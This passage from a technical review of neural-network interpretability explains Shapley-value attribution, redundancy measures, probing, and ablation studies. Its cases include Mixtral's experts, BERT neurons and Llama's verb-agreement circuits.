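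The same calculation does not fully explain why neuron 0 ranks first. Ablating the neuron removes both connections, which together contribute 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Its ranking must therefore also depend on what happens when other neurons are missing. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute the ranking to the self-connection because most of the neuron's other connections contributed very little, but their mechanism explains the connections better than it explains the neuron as a whole.

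### Interactions between pairs

A unit's Shapley value does not show which other units its effect depends on. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore also calculated an interaction score for each pair of connections:

interaction(i, j) = φ(i and j as one unit) − φ(i, with j ablated) − φ(j, with i ablated)

A positive score, which they call net synergy, means that the pair contributes more than its members do separately. A negative score, or net redundancy, means that it contributes less. The table shows the formula applied to networks of only two units.

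| Pair | Both off | First on | Second on | Both on | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 |
| Both are necessary (AND) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | +1 |
| Each adds half | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Self-connection and opposing input | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, −0.5 | +1 |

The Shapley values are the same in the first three rows, but the interaction scores differ. The AND pair and the antagonistic pair both get +1, so the interaction score does not distinguish them. In the Space Invaders network, the self-connection and the input from neuron −4 had the highest synergy score. Fakhar and Hilgetag used an additional test to identify antagonism. They looked for connections that lowered the game score when their partner was cut but raised it when their partner was intact.

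These scores are less certain than the individual values. There are 1,275 pairs of connections, so the researchers used 100 orderings per calculation instead of 1,000. They applied the antagonism test only to pairs whose interaction was more than two standard deviations from the mean, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary.

Averaging can also hide an interaction if a pair is redundant in some contexts and synergistic in others. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, make a related objection to signed pair scores in general. Their example is a three-way XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Knowing any two inputs doesn't help predict the output unless the third is also known. Some standard indices give every pair a score of 0, which misses the three-way interaction. Others spread it over the pairs as scores of plus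 or minus 1/4, as if the pairs interacted. The proof covers this type of function, and Aghilar and colleagues do not claim that pair scores always fail.

Their alternative calculates the interaction separately for every set of other units that might be on, then reports the strongest synergy and the strongest redundancy as two numbers. They applied this to ten attention heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, which required testing all 1,024 combinations of heads. One redundant pair, a duplicate-token head and an induction head that both help detect a repeated name, had a redundancy of 0.226 and a synergy of 0. Pairs that combined the induction head with an S-inhibition head, which steers the name movers away from the repeated name, had an average synergy of 0.383 and almost no redundancy.

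The results for the three name movers are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues had shown that GPT-2 compensates almost completely when all three are ablated, but here the name movers' average synergy (0.272) was higher than their average redundancy (0.165). One reason may be that the ten heads tested did not include any backup name movers, since a pair score can only reveal redundancy between tested units.

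### The index of distributed computation

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, summarise a whole network's contributions in one number, the index of distributed computation (D). Each contribution is first squared and divided by the sum of the squares, which gives every unit a share p:

p(i) = φ(i)² / Σ φ(j)²

D is the entropy of these shares divided by the largest value that the entropy could have in a network of N units:

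D = −Σ p(i) log p(i) / log N

The entropy is 0 if one unit has the entire share and log N if all the shares are equal, so D ranges from 0 to 1. A D near 1 does not imply that the network needs most of its units, as three simple cases show.

In a network of 100 units, each of which can perform the task alone, the first unit in each ordering gets all the credit. Each unit comes first in 1/100 of the orderings, so every Shapley value is 1/100. If the task requires all 100 units, the last unit in each ordering gets all the credit, and every Shapley value is again 1/100. If the task requires 50 units and any 50 will do, the fiftieth unit gets all the credit, with the same result. D is 1 in all three networks, although their minimal sufficient sets have 1, 100 and 50 members.

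D also depends on the width of the network. If a network has 50 units that all contribute equally, D is 1. Adding 150 units that contribute nothing lowers D to log 50 / log 200, or about 0.74. D is therefore misleading for comparing networks of different widths, such as the digit classifiers discussed later, unless it is converted back into a number of units. Raising N to the power D does this, because 50^1 and 200^0.74 are both about 50. This "effective number" corrects for width, but it would still be 100 in all three of the 100-unit networks.

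In the XOR networks, D moves in the opposite direction from the proportion of units that the network needs. Both neurons are necessary in the two-neuron version, where the contributions are 1.5 and 0.5. Their squares are 2.25 and 0.25, which gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and a D of about 0.47. In the version with five copies of each neuron, every copy of h1 contributes about 0.26 correct answers and every copy of h2 about 0.14, so D rises to about 0.93, although five of the ten neurons are sufficient.

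| Network | Contribution of each unit | D | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units, any one is enough | 1/100 | 1 | 1 of 100 |
| 100 units, any 50 are enough | 1/100 | 1 | 50 of 100 |
| 100 units, all are necessary | 1/100 | 1 | 100 of 100 |
| XOR, two neurons | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.47 | 2 of 2 |
| XOR, five copies of each | 0.26 and 0.14 | 0.93 | 5 of 10 |

Squaring the contributions also removes their signs, so a harmful unit counts the same as an equally helpful one, and it gives much more weight to large contributions. Suppose one unit contributes 0.5 and 50 others contribute 0.01 each. The small units together provide half of the performance, but D is only 0.04. Without squaring, it would be 0.67. A low D therefore means that a few contributions are much larger than the rest, but the rest may still add up to a large share of the performance.

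Estimates of D also contain sampling error. In the network where any one of 100 units is enough, a sample of 1,000 orderings would put each unit first about ten times, give or take three. These chance differences make equal contributions look unequal, so the estimated D would be about 0.96 instead of 1.

D measures how evenly Shapley values divide the credit for a network's performance. It helps detect a few dominant units, but it cannot count the units the network needs or distinguish redundancy from division of labour.

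### Distinguishing redundancy from division of labour

D is calculated from the contributions of single units, which cannot reveal redundancy, as Dixit and colleagues acknowledge. Two redundant units, such as the heads of the OR gate, split the credit equally. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses such a pair to prove that Shapley values cannot detect redundancy.

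Redundant units can have unequal Shapley values. Zheng and Raskutti give an example with input variables instead of neurons, in which X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and X3 influences the outcome. Once X3 is known, X1 and X2 provide no further information about the outcome, but their Shapley values are 2/6 and 5/6, compared with 11/6 for X3. The index D would be about 0.52, although X3 is sufficient by itself.

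The simplest additional measurement is the network's performance with different numbers of units switched on. MSA already produces these data, because it adds units one at a time in each ordering. If any one of the 100 units is enough, performance reaches its maximum with the first unit. If all 100 are necessary, it stays at zero until the last. If any 50 are enough, but no fewer, it jumps to its maximum at the fiftieth. Averaging each unit's contributions over all positions discards this information, so researchers should report the whole curve alongside D.

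This curve gives the size of the smallest sufficient set only when the units are interchangeable. Suppose that a task requires five particular units out of 100 and no others. A random set of 50 would include all five only about 3% of the time, so average performance would remain low until almost every unit was on.

In that example, ranking the units by Shapley value and keeping the top five would give the right answer. But ranking can fail when the units are redundant. In the ten-neuron XOR network, all five copies of h1 rank above every copy of h2. If we keep neurons in order of rank and set the rest to zero, the network needs nine neurons to give the correct output for all four inputs, even though three copies of h1 and two of h2 are enough. The reliable way to show that a small set is sufficient is to search for one directly and test it.

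Aghilar and colleagues replace each unit's single score with three. They calculate these from the unit's contribution when no other unit under test is on, which is its solo contribution, and from its smallest and largest contributions in any context. Uniqueness is the smallest contribution, redundancy is the solo contribution minus the smallest, and synergy is the largest contribution minus the solo contribution.

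If any one of the 100 units is enough, each unit contributes 1 alone and 0 at worst, so its redundancy is 1 and its synergy is 0. If all 100 are necessary, each contributes 0 alone and 1 at best, so its redundancy is 0 and its synergy is 1. The method therefore distinguishes these two extremes, which D does not. But if any two units are enough, each unit again contributes 0 alone and gets the same scores as when all 100 are necessary. Its redundancy is 0 even though the network could lose 98 units without harm. Performance curves would distinguish these two cases.

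### Removing experts from Mixtral

Dixit and colleagues also applied MSA to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model in which each MLP layer consists of eight experts. A router sends each token to two of them, so the model uses only 13 billion of its parameters per token, according to *Mixtral of Experts* (2024). Dixit and colleagues treated each of the 256 experts as a unit and left the attention heads on.

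Testing every combination would have required 2^256 runs. Dixit and colleagues instead sampled 1,000 orderings, which still took nine days on one A100 GPU. They ranked the experts by their contributions to arithmetic tasks, then removed experts and measured the effect on accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

They removed the 70 lowest-ranked experts in one experiment, which tests whether the other 186 are sufficient. In another they removed the top expert, which tests whether it is necessary, and in a third they removed the top 40, which tests whether those form a necessary set. None of these removals tests whether a small group of experts would be sufficient alone.

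In independent experiments reported in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025), Su, Li and colleagues removed a single expert from Mixtral, Expert 3 in Layer 1, which is probably the one that Dixit and colleagues ranked first. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 57.3% to 24.3%. Removing experts at random did not reduce accuracy, which averaged 58.2% over five runs.

By comparison, *MoE Pathfinder* (2025) reports 44.2% on GSM8K after removing a quarter of Mixtral's experts and 38.7% after removing half, using a selection method designed to preserve performance. The two studies may not have run GSM8K in the same way, but their results suggest that losing one particular expert can do more damage than losing 128 carefully chosen ones.

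Removing this expert also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 67.8% to 42.5%. Su and colleagues found that its outputs reach a maximum of 5,600, compared with 302 for the next-highest expert. These outputs create the "massive activations" that later layers rely on to form attention sinks, which are tokens that absorb much of the heads' attention. Without the expert, this mechanism collapses throughout the model. A unit that contributes heavily to an arithmetic task may therefore support almost everything the model does rather than specialise in arithmetic.

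Counting how often the router uses each expert would not have identified it. *EAC-MoE* (2025) found that Mixtral's router selects all but a few experts about equally often. An evenness index calculated from those frequencies would be close to 1, even though the effects of removing the experts are very uneven.

Substitutes for Shapley values that take less compute can have the same weakness. *SHAPE* (2026) scores experts from records of which ones the router activates together, so it does not need to rerun the model with experts removed. The method does not aim to recover exact Shapley values, and it is practical for compressing models. But routing records alone cannot show that one expert's output is far larger than any other's or that later layers depend on it.

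Newer models also have experts of this kind. When Su and colleagues removed three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 89.6% to 42.4%. Removing ten of the 15,677 experts in DeepSeek-R1 reduced its average score on five difficult reasoning, mathematics and programming tests from 75.6% to 1.8%, while removing randomly chosen experts made almost no difference.

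## Information held by many units and units the network relies on

After ablation, the network has to compute its answer with the units that remain. In another common experiment, researchers copy some of the network's activations and train a new readout, called a probe, to predict the answer from them. A probe can succeed with fewer units than the network itself needs, as the refitted readout in the XOR example showed.

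A probe can also succeed with units that the network ignores. Suppose three neurons have activations p, q and p + q, and the network's readout gives them weights of 1, −1 and 0, so its answer is p − q.

| Neurons kept | Weights a probe would learn | Probe's output | Network's own output, other neuron at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | 1, −1 | p − q | p − q |
| p and p + q | 2, −1 | p − q | p |
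| q and p + q | −2, 1 | p − q | −q |

The network uses the first two neurons for different parts of the task and doesn't use the third. Probing makes the layer look redundant, because any two of the three neurons are sufficient for a probe and no single neuron is necessary.

### Random subsets of a vision model's last layer

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) studied image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They picked neurons at random from the last hidden layer and trained a linear probe on only those neurons' activations to perform a different task. The main tasks were CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 (everyday objects and animals in 10 and 100 classes), Oxford-IIIT-Pets (37 classes) and Flowers (102 classes). In ResNet50, whose last hidden layer has 2,048 neurons, a probe on a random 20% of the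 neurons came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR10.

Accuracy varied little between five equally sized random subsets of neurons. If only a few neurons had held the relevant information, subsets that included them would have done much better than the rest. Nanda and colleagues call this pattern diffused redundancy, meaning that many random subsets above a certain size perform about as well as the whole layer.

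Their measure of diffused redundancy, DR, is the fraction of neurons that an experimenter can discard at random while keeping a chosen share of the full layer's performance:

DR = 1 − f / N

Here N is the number of neurons in the layer, and f is the smallest number of randomly chosen neurons whose average performance reaches the chosen share. The table gives DR for a share of 90%, with the corresponding number of neurons in brackets. The values are approximate because the researchers tested only a few subset sizes.

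| Model | Neurons in layer | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 0.70 (115) | 0.50 (192) | 0.50 (192) | 0.80 (77) |
| ViT S-32 | 384 | 0.70 (115) | 0.50 (192) | 0.50 (192) | 0.70 (115) |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 0.80 (102) | 0.50 (256) | 0.50 (256) | 0.90 (51) |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 0.90 (205) | 0.50 (1,024) | 0.20 (1,638) | 0.90 (205) |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 0.95 (102) | 0.80 (410) | 0.50 (1,024) | 0.95 (102) |
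| VGG16 | 4,096 | 0.95 (205) | 0.80 (819) | 0.80 (819) | 0.95 (205) |

For CIFAR10, all six models need about 100 to 200 random neurons, although the widest layer has more than ten times as many neurons as the narrowest. The higher DR of the wide layers on this task therefore mostly reflects their width. This pattern doesn't hold for Flowers, where the number ranges from 192 to 1,638.

Accuracy falls fastest on CIFAR100 and Flowers as neurons are removed, which Nanda and colleagues tentatively attribute to the larger number of classes in these datasets. Within each task, a few classes account for most of the loss. The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, a standard index of income inequality, and found that accuracy became more unequal between classes as they removed neurons. With the smallest subsets, the probe gave nearly the same answer for every image. A probe that keeps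 90% of the full accuracy may therefore recognise most classes as well as before but a few very badly.

Diffused redundancy (DR) requires a wide enough layer. In a version of ResNet50 with only eight neurons in its last hidden layer, the probe needed about 90% of them. Dropout during pretraining made almost no difference to DR, although one might expect it to spread information more widely. Pretraining on a larger dataset raised DR, as did adversarial training, which uses images altered to make the network misclassify them.

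To find out why random subsets work, Nanda and colleagues compared them with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. A probe on random neurons did worse than a probe on the same number of top principal components when that number was below about 20% of the layer's size, but the two performed similarly above that. So a large enough random subset captures roughly as much of the variation as is possible with that many dimensions.

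Different groups of neurons can hold the same information even when no two neurons are duplicates. Suppose 100 neurons in a layer each compute a different weighted sum of the same five quantities. Almost any five of those neurons are enough to recover all five quantities, because their outputs give five equations in five unknowns.

Nanda and colleagues also tried random projections, which replace the layer with a smaller number of random mixtures of all its neurons. In ResNet50, probes on random projections did significantly worse than probes on the same number of actual neurons, so something about the individual neurons makes them easier for a probe to use. Real layers are therefore more complicated than the imaginary layer, where five random mixtures would work as well as five neurons.

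### Selected neurons in BERT and XLNet

Far fewer neurons are often enough if the experimenter chooses them carefully. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) studied BERT and XLNet, two early transformer language models. Their "neurons" are the individual numbers in each layer's output, not the neurons inside the MLP layers. Each model has an embedding layer and 12 transformer layers, each with 768 neurons, for a total of 9,984.

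Dalvi and colleagues used four tasks that required a label for every word and seven that required a judgement about a sentence or a pair of sentences. For each task, they trained a classifier on all 9,984 neurons and ranked the neurons by the classifier's weights. They then trained new classifiers on growing sets of top-ranked neurons until one reached at least 97% of the original performance.

| Task | What the classifier predicts | Training examples | Neurons, BERT | Neurons, XLNet |
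|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS | part of speech of each word | 150,000 words | 290 | 280 |
| SEM | semantic category of each word | 150,000 words | 330 | 290 |
| CCG | detailed grammatical category of each word | 150,000 words | 330 | 690 |
| Chunking | which phrase each word belongs to | 150,000 words | 750 | 660 |
| MNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | 30 | 90 |
| QQP | whether two questions mean the same | 363,846 | 10 | 20 |
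| QNLI | whether a sentence answers a question | 104,743 | 40 | 20 |
| SST-2 | positive or negative sentiment | 67,349 | 30 | 70 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are | 5,749 | 290 | 300 |
| MRPC | whether two sentences are paraphrases | 3,668 | 190 | 170 |
| RTE | whether one sentence follows from another | 2,490 | 320 | 400 |

Ten neurons gave 90.8% accuracy on QQP, and all 9,984 gave 91.2%. In BERT, the word-level tasks needed an average of 425 neurons and the sentence-level tasks 130. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that word-level tasks need more capacity because the model has to store knowledge about every word, whereas for sentence-level tasks it learns to condense its features into a few high-level ones.

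This comparison is also hard to interpret because the activations for the two groups of tasks came from different models. Those for word-level tasks came from the original pretrained models. For sentence-level tasks, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on the task, because the activations that summarise a whole sentence are not useful until then. Fine-tuning moves the last layers towards representing the answer, so a handful of neurons may be sufficient because the model has already computed the answer and stored it in those layers.

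The sentence-level results fit this explanation. The four tasks with the most training examples needed 10 to 90 neurons, while the three with the fewest needed 170 to 400, a difference that the average for sentence-level tasks doesn't show. More fine-tuning may concentrate the answer in fewer neurons, but neuron rankings based on few examples are also less reliable, which could inflate the count.

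Dalvi and colleagues extracted only one set per task, because trying every combination would be infeasible. As in the XOR network, a smaller set may exist, and many other small sets might work too.

In another experiment, closer to random selection, they grouped neurons with highly correlated activations, without using task labels, and kept one random neuron per group. In BERT this removed 85% of the neurons on average, while accuracy across the tasks fell from 88.3% to 88.2%. In a stricter version, about 95% of the groups contained only neurons from the same layer or neighbouring ones.

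Part of this redundancy may come from counting neurons across all 13 layers. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a given position in the stream often has similar values before and after a layer, and the count may include similar information several times. For the four word-level tasks in BERT, the grouping left between 789 and 795 neurons, close to the 768 in a single layer. Nanda and colleagues avoided this repeated counting by sampling within one layer.

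If a probe works on a small set of selected neurons, those neurons contain enough information for its task. Success with random subsets shows that the information isn't confined to a few neurons, because a random subset would usually miss some of them. In the same layer, ten selected neurons or several hundred random ones can be enough for the same probe.

### Removing dimensions from text embeddings

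Text encoders turn a passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Search systems use embeddings to retrieve documents whose lists are similar to a query's. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) removed random positions, or dimensions, from the embeddings of six encoders and measured the effect on 26 tasks. With half the dimensions removed, the encoders kept about 95% of their performance on classification and 90% on retrieval. Ten different random removals gave similar results.

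The retrieval result is particularly useful because the system ranks documents by comparing the remaining numbers, without a new classifier. But these numbers are the encoder's final output, so the experiment doesn't show how many units inside the encoder were needed to produce them.

How many dimensions an embedding can lose without performing much worse depends heavily on the encoder and the task. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, kept 8 dimensions, or 0.2%, of the embeddings from gte-Qwen2 and SFR-2 and found little loss on classification. E5-large lost about 13 points with 128 dimensions, or 12.5% of its original length. Across the models, retrieval and sentence similarity were more sensitive to losing dimensions than classification was.

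Shortened embeddings can work well even without Matryoshka training, a method used in many newer encoders that rewards a model for producing embeddings that still work when shortened to certain lengths. *To MRL or not to MRL* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2026) compared five pairs of encoders that differed only in whether they were trained this way. When dimensions were cut from the end of each embedding, the ordinary encoders almost always did better than their Matryoshka counterparts until about 80% of the dimensions were gone, and Matryoshka training helped only with heavier cuts.

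The 2025 study found little evidence that duplication among the dimensions explains these results. Takeshita and colleagues saved copies of two encoders at several points in training. Correlations between dimensions fell during training, but a half-length embedding retained about the same share of performance throughout.

They propose instead that many dimensions are slightly harmful, so a random cut would remove helpful and harmful dimensions together, and their effects would partly cancel. In E5-large, removing any one of 430 of the 1,024 dimensions raised the average classification score. Each change was less than a tenth of a percentage point, and single removals can miss redundant units, so it is uncertain whether any one of these dimensions is harmful. Removing the harmful dimensions as a group is a better test. This lowered performance much less than removing random dimensions did,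 and sometimes improved it.

Takeshita and colleagues also shortened the embeddings that large language models use to predict the next token. Performance fell little or not at all on some text-generation tasks, but severely on others. A model generating a passage uses a shortened embedding for every token, so errors have more chances to accumulate.

### What a successful probe establishes

If a probe succeeds on a subset of units, those units contain the answer in a form the probe can extract. If probes succeed on most random subsets of a certain size, the information is spread widely over the layer. Showing that the computation is also distributed requires evidence that the network uses this information.

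If a network's own readout can still give the right answers on the task the network was trained for when part of the last hidden layer is ablated, a linear probe on the remaining neurons can do at least as well. The probe could learn the same weights as the readout and add a constant for whatever the ablated neurons supply. With enough training data, the smallest set of neurons that works for a probe is therefore no larger than the smallest set that works for the network.

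The number of neurons a probe uses gives a lower limit on the number the network needs only if the probe uses the smallest set that works. Choosing neurons by ranking or random sampling doesn't guarantee finding that set, so a published count of 200 neurons is compatible with a network that needs 50 neurons or 1,000.

In earlier layers, a linear probe's accuracy on a subset of units doesn't limit the network's accuracy with that subset. Later layers can apply nonlinear functions to the remaining activations, so the network might succeed where the probe fails.

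In their main experiments, Nanda and colleagues add probes to a layer of an ImageNet classifier, which has no readout of its own for a new task such as CIFAR10. The probes show how much of the layer the new task needs, which matters for saving computation, but they don't show how many neurons the classifier uses to recognise ImageNet photographs.

Probes can succeed even on an untrained network. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, generated data from two hidden quantities and passed it through small networks with random weights. Once the networks were about 100 neurons wide, a linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly. A wide random network computes so many different functions of its input that some weighted sum of them approximates almost any smooth target.

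To distinguish trained from untrained networks, they also ran the prediction in reverse and measured how much of the layer's variation the two quantities could explain. In networks 1,024 neurons wide, they explained about 20% without training, 78% after ordinary training, and 99% after training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The probe was nearly perfect in all three cases, so running the same probe on an untrained copy of a network is a useful control. Even the reverse test measures only what the layer represents, and a later layer could still ignore it.

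### Activity and contribution

A unit's activity is an unreliable guide to its contribution because the contribution also depends on how later parts of the network use that activity. For example, a neuron might add its inputs and apply tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. An input of 1 contributes tanh(1) = 0.76 if it is the only input. If a second input is also 1, the output is tanh(2) = 0.96, and each input has a Shapley value of 0.48. If the second input is 3 instead, the first input's Shapley value falls to 0.38, although its activity is still 1.

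In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in an echo state network with 36 units. In this type of network, the connections between the hidden units stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts only the readout. The task was to continue a chaotic time series. The researchers used MSA to divide the network's output at every time step among the units.

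A unit's activity and its contribution often looked very different. One unit was almost silent, with activity between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet its contribution was large. Units with similar activity could also have very different contributions. Readout weights explained part of the difference. The unit with the largest weight had a small range of activity and a large range of contributions, and the reverse was true for the unit with the smallest weight. This pattern recurred in 50 repetitions with different random seeds.

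The rest of the gap arises because ablating one unit changes the activity of the others. This network also feeds its output back into itself, and small changes in a chaotic series can grow quickly. Some of the nearly silent unit's large contribution may therefore reflect how far the series diverges without it. The effect might be weaker in a network that processes each input once, such as an image classifier.

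In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured the contributions of channels in ResNet-50 on 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A channel is the output of one filter across the whole image. They used integrated gradients to divide the score of the model's top-ranked class among the channels of each layer.

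They compared how unevenly activations and contributions were distributed across channels, using an index that is 0 when all channels are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero. Contributions were more concentrated than activations in every layer they examined, and became more concentrated with depth. They also found that a very active channel can lower the score of the predicted class. Counting active channels would therefore overestimate how many support the prediction.

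Integrated gradients only estimate what would happen if a channel were missing, so Melander and colleagues also tested their results by ablation. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that finds recurring patterns in data, to identify groups of channels that contribute together. For the class "black widow", ablating 2% of a layer's channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across all 1,000 classes, selecting channels by contribution worked better than selecting them by activation, and required fewer channels to eliminate a class. In a vision transformer, contributions were also more concentrated than activations, but ablation was less effective.

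These ablations leave ResNet-50's later layers and readout unchanged, so they are direct evidence about what the network relies on. When the researchers did the reverse and kept only the selected channels, the network could accurately classify only the target class. This is weaker evidence of sufficiency than it seems, because a network that labelled every image "black widow" would also score perfectly on black widows and fail on everything else. To show that the channels can recognise the spider, the test would also need to count how often the reduced network gives that label to other images.

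## Small sets of neurons that carry single tasks in language models

Some of the clearest evidence for small sufficient sets in language models comes from experiments that ablate nearly all the MLP neurons at once. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this to Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 MLP neurons in 32 layers, and found that about 200 were enough for the model to make verbs agree with their subjects. How to interpret that number depends on which parts of the model were not ablated and what the test measured.

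### Choosing between "is" and "are"

The prompts came from a benchmark that Marks and colleagues published in 2025. Each prompt stops just before a verb and has a second version that switches one noun between singular and plural, so that the other form of the verb becomes correct.

| Dataset | Prompt and correct verb | Changed prompt and correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents (are) | The parent (is) |
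| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers (like) | The athlete that the manager (likes) |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like (does) | The athletes that the managers like (do) |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars (have) | The secretary near the cars (has) |

For each dataset, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to score the neurons and 40 other pairs to test the result. They kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit, mean-ablated all the others, and measured the logit difference between the correct verb and the other form. They repeated this with circuits of different sizes to find how many neurons the model needed.

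They evaluated each circuit with two formulas, in which m is the average logit difference:

Faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

Completeness = [m(rest) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

Here m(all) is the result for the intact model, m(none) is the result with every neuron under test ablated, m(circuit) is the result with only the circuit on, and m(rest) is the result with only the circuit off. Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 4 and ablating all the neurons under test leaves 0.5. If the circuit alone gives 3.65, its faithfulness is (3.65 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5) = 0.9. If ablating only the circuit leaves 0.85, its completeness is (0.85 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5) = 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and, despite the name, 0 on completeness.

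A backup group that could do the whole task without the circuit would keep the completeness score close to 1.

### Why neurons give smaller circuits than layer outputs

Earlier circuit studies often used the outputs of MLP layers as their units, rather than the neurons inside them. In Llama, each neuron calculates two weighted sums, g and u, of the residual stream, and its activation is SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU. The layer's down-projection then multiplies each neuron's list of 4,096 output weights by the neuron's activation and adds up the resulting lists. Each number in the layer's output therefore combines the activations of all 14,336 neurons in the layer.

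Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and only four output weights, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and a later component reads the outputs with the same four weights. The outputs are 1, 1, −1 and 1, and the later component receives 0.5 from each, or 2 in total. An experimenter has to keep one unit when counting activations but four when counting outputs, because each output carries a quarter of the signal.

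In Llama, circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. The ratio was similar in Gemma 2 2B, and activation circuits were also much smaller in Gemma 2 9B. The activations' scores varied more and had more extreme values, so the few highest-scoring activations accounted for more of the total effect.

Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because activations form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture gives individual neurons a special status. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align features with individual neurons. Positions in the residual stream have no such status. In principle, we could rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it without changing the model's answers, even though each position would then hold a different mixture of the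 original values.

*Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for features to correspond to single neurons. It proves that in a simplified model of a neural code, where activations cannot be negative and the energy they use is limited, the best code gives each underlying variable its own neuron. The proof does not directly cover Llama, because Llama's activations can be negative.

Dalvi and colleagues also counted positions in layer outputs as "neurons", so their counts of 10 to 750 in BERT and XLNet are not comparable with the 200 in Llama. The difference between probing and ablation is a second reason not to compare them.

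### Scoring neurons with RelP

The hundredfold difference appeared when Arora and colleagues scored the units with integrated gradients, using ten backward passes. With those scores, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Scoring with RelP instead eliminated this difference in size.

RelP multiplies the difference between a neuron's activations on the two versions of a prompt by a modified gradient. The modification matters where an activation function is locally flat. For example, SiLU(z) is z multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on z. At z = −1.28, SiLU is about −0.28 but its slope is about 0, so multiplying the input by the slope assigns the input almost no credit. RelP treats the multiplier, about 0.22 here, as a constant and uses it as the slope, so the credit is −1.28 × 0.22 ≈ −0.28, the function's actual value.

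RelP also treats the attention weights and the divisor that normalises the residual stream as constants. When two factors are multiplied, it halves the credit each receives to avoid counting their product twice. For example, if g = 3 and u = 2, their product is 6, but multiplying each factor by its gradient gives them 6 each. Halving these credits makes them add up to 6. These changes affect only the scoring, which needs a single backward pass, and the ablation tests use the original model.

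With RelP, about 200 neurons achieved nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement task. As with other circuit searches, that number is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest sufficient set. RelP can also miss redundant units. In the OR gate described earlier, the same rule gives the ReLU a multiplier of 0 when both heads are on, so both heads still score 0. The evidence against a large backup group in Llama therefore comes from the completeness test, not the RelP scores.

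### What the 200 neurons do not include

The circuit contained only MLP neurons, so all 1,024 attention heads stayed on. In "The secretaries near the cars", the heads have to move information about the subject from "secretaries" to the end of the prompt, which MLP neurons can't do. Both formulas also subtract m(none), which removes whatever the heads achieve without variation in the MLP neurons. A faithfulness near 1 therefore means that 200 neurons reproduce almost everything the MLP neurons jointly add to the choice of verb, not that the model could run on 200 neurons.

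Mean ablation also preserves whatever the prompts have in common. Suppose one neuron responds whenever a verb should come next and adds 5 to the logits of both "is" and "are", while another responds to plural subjects and adds 2 to "are". If we keep only the plural neuron, mean ablation holds the verb neuron at its usual activation, so "are" gets 7 and "is" gets 5. With zero ablation, "are" gets 2 and "is" gets 0, so the logit difference is still 2, but a different word might now have the highest logit.

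The experiment isolates the choice between singular and plural from everything else involved in producing a verb. The paired prompts narrow it further, because RelP gives a score of 0 to any neuron with the same activation on both versions of a prompt. This is a sensible design for finding the neurons that make the model write "are" instead of "is", but far more neurons could be involved in writing a grammatical sentence.

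Arora and colleagues addressed some of these concerns by repeating the experiment with unpaired prompts. They scored each neuron by comparing its activation with zero rather than with its activation on a matching prompt. MLP neurons still gave the smallest circuits, and RelP still did better than integrated gradients, under both mean ablation and zero ablation.

The result of their comparison between kinds of unit therefore does not depend on paired prompts or mean ablation, but the figure of about 200 comes from the experiments that used both. The unpaired experiments also measured success by the logit difference between two forms of a verb, so they still did not test the rest of what a model does to produce a verb.

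Another complication makes the number too high: the circuit treats a neuron at two token positions as two units, so a neuron that matters at both "secretaries" and "cars" counts twice. The effect is small, at least among the 100 highest-scoring units that Arora and colleagues list for the prepositional-phrase dataset, which are 91 different neurons. Of those 100 units, 82 are at the last position before the verb.

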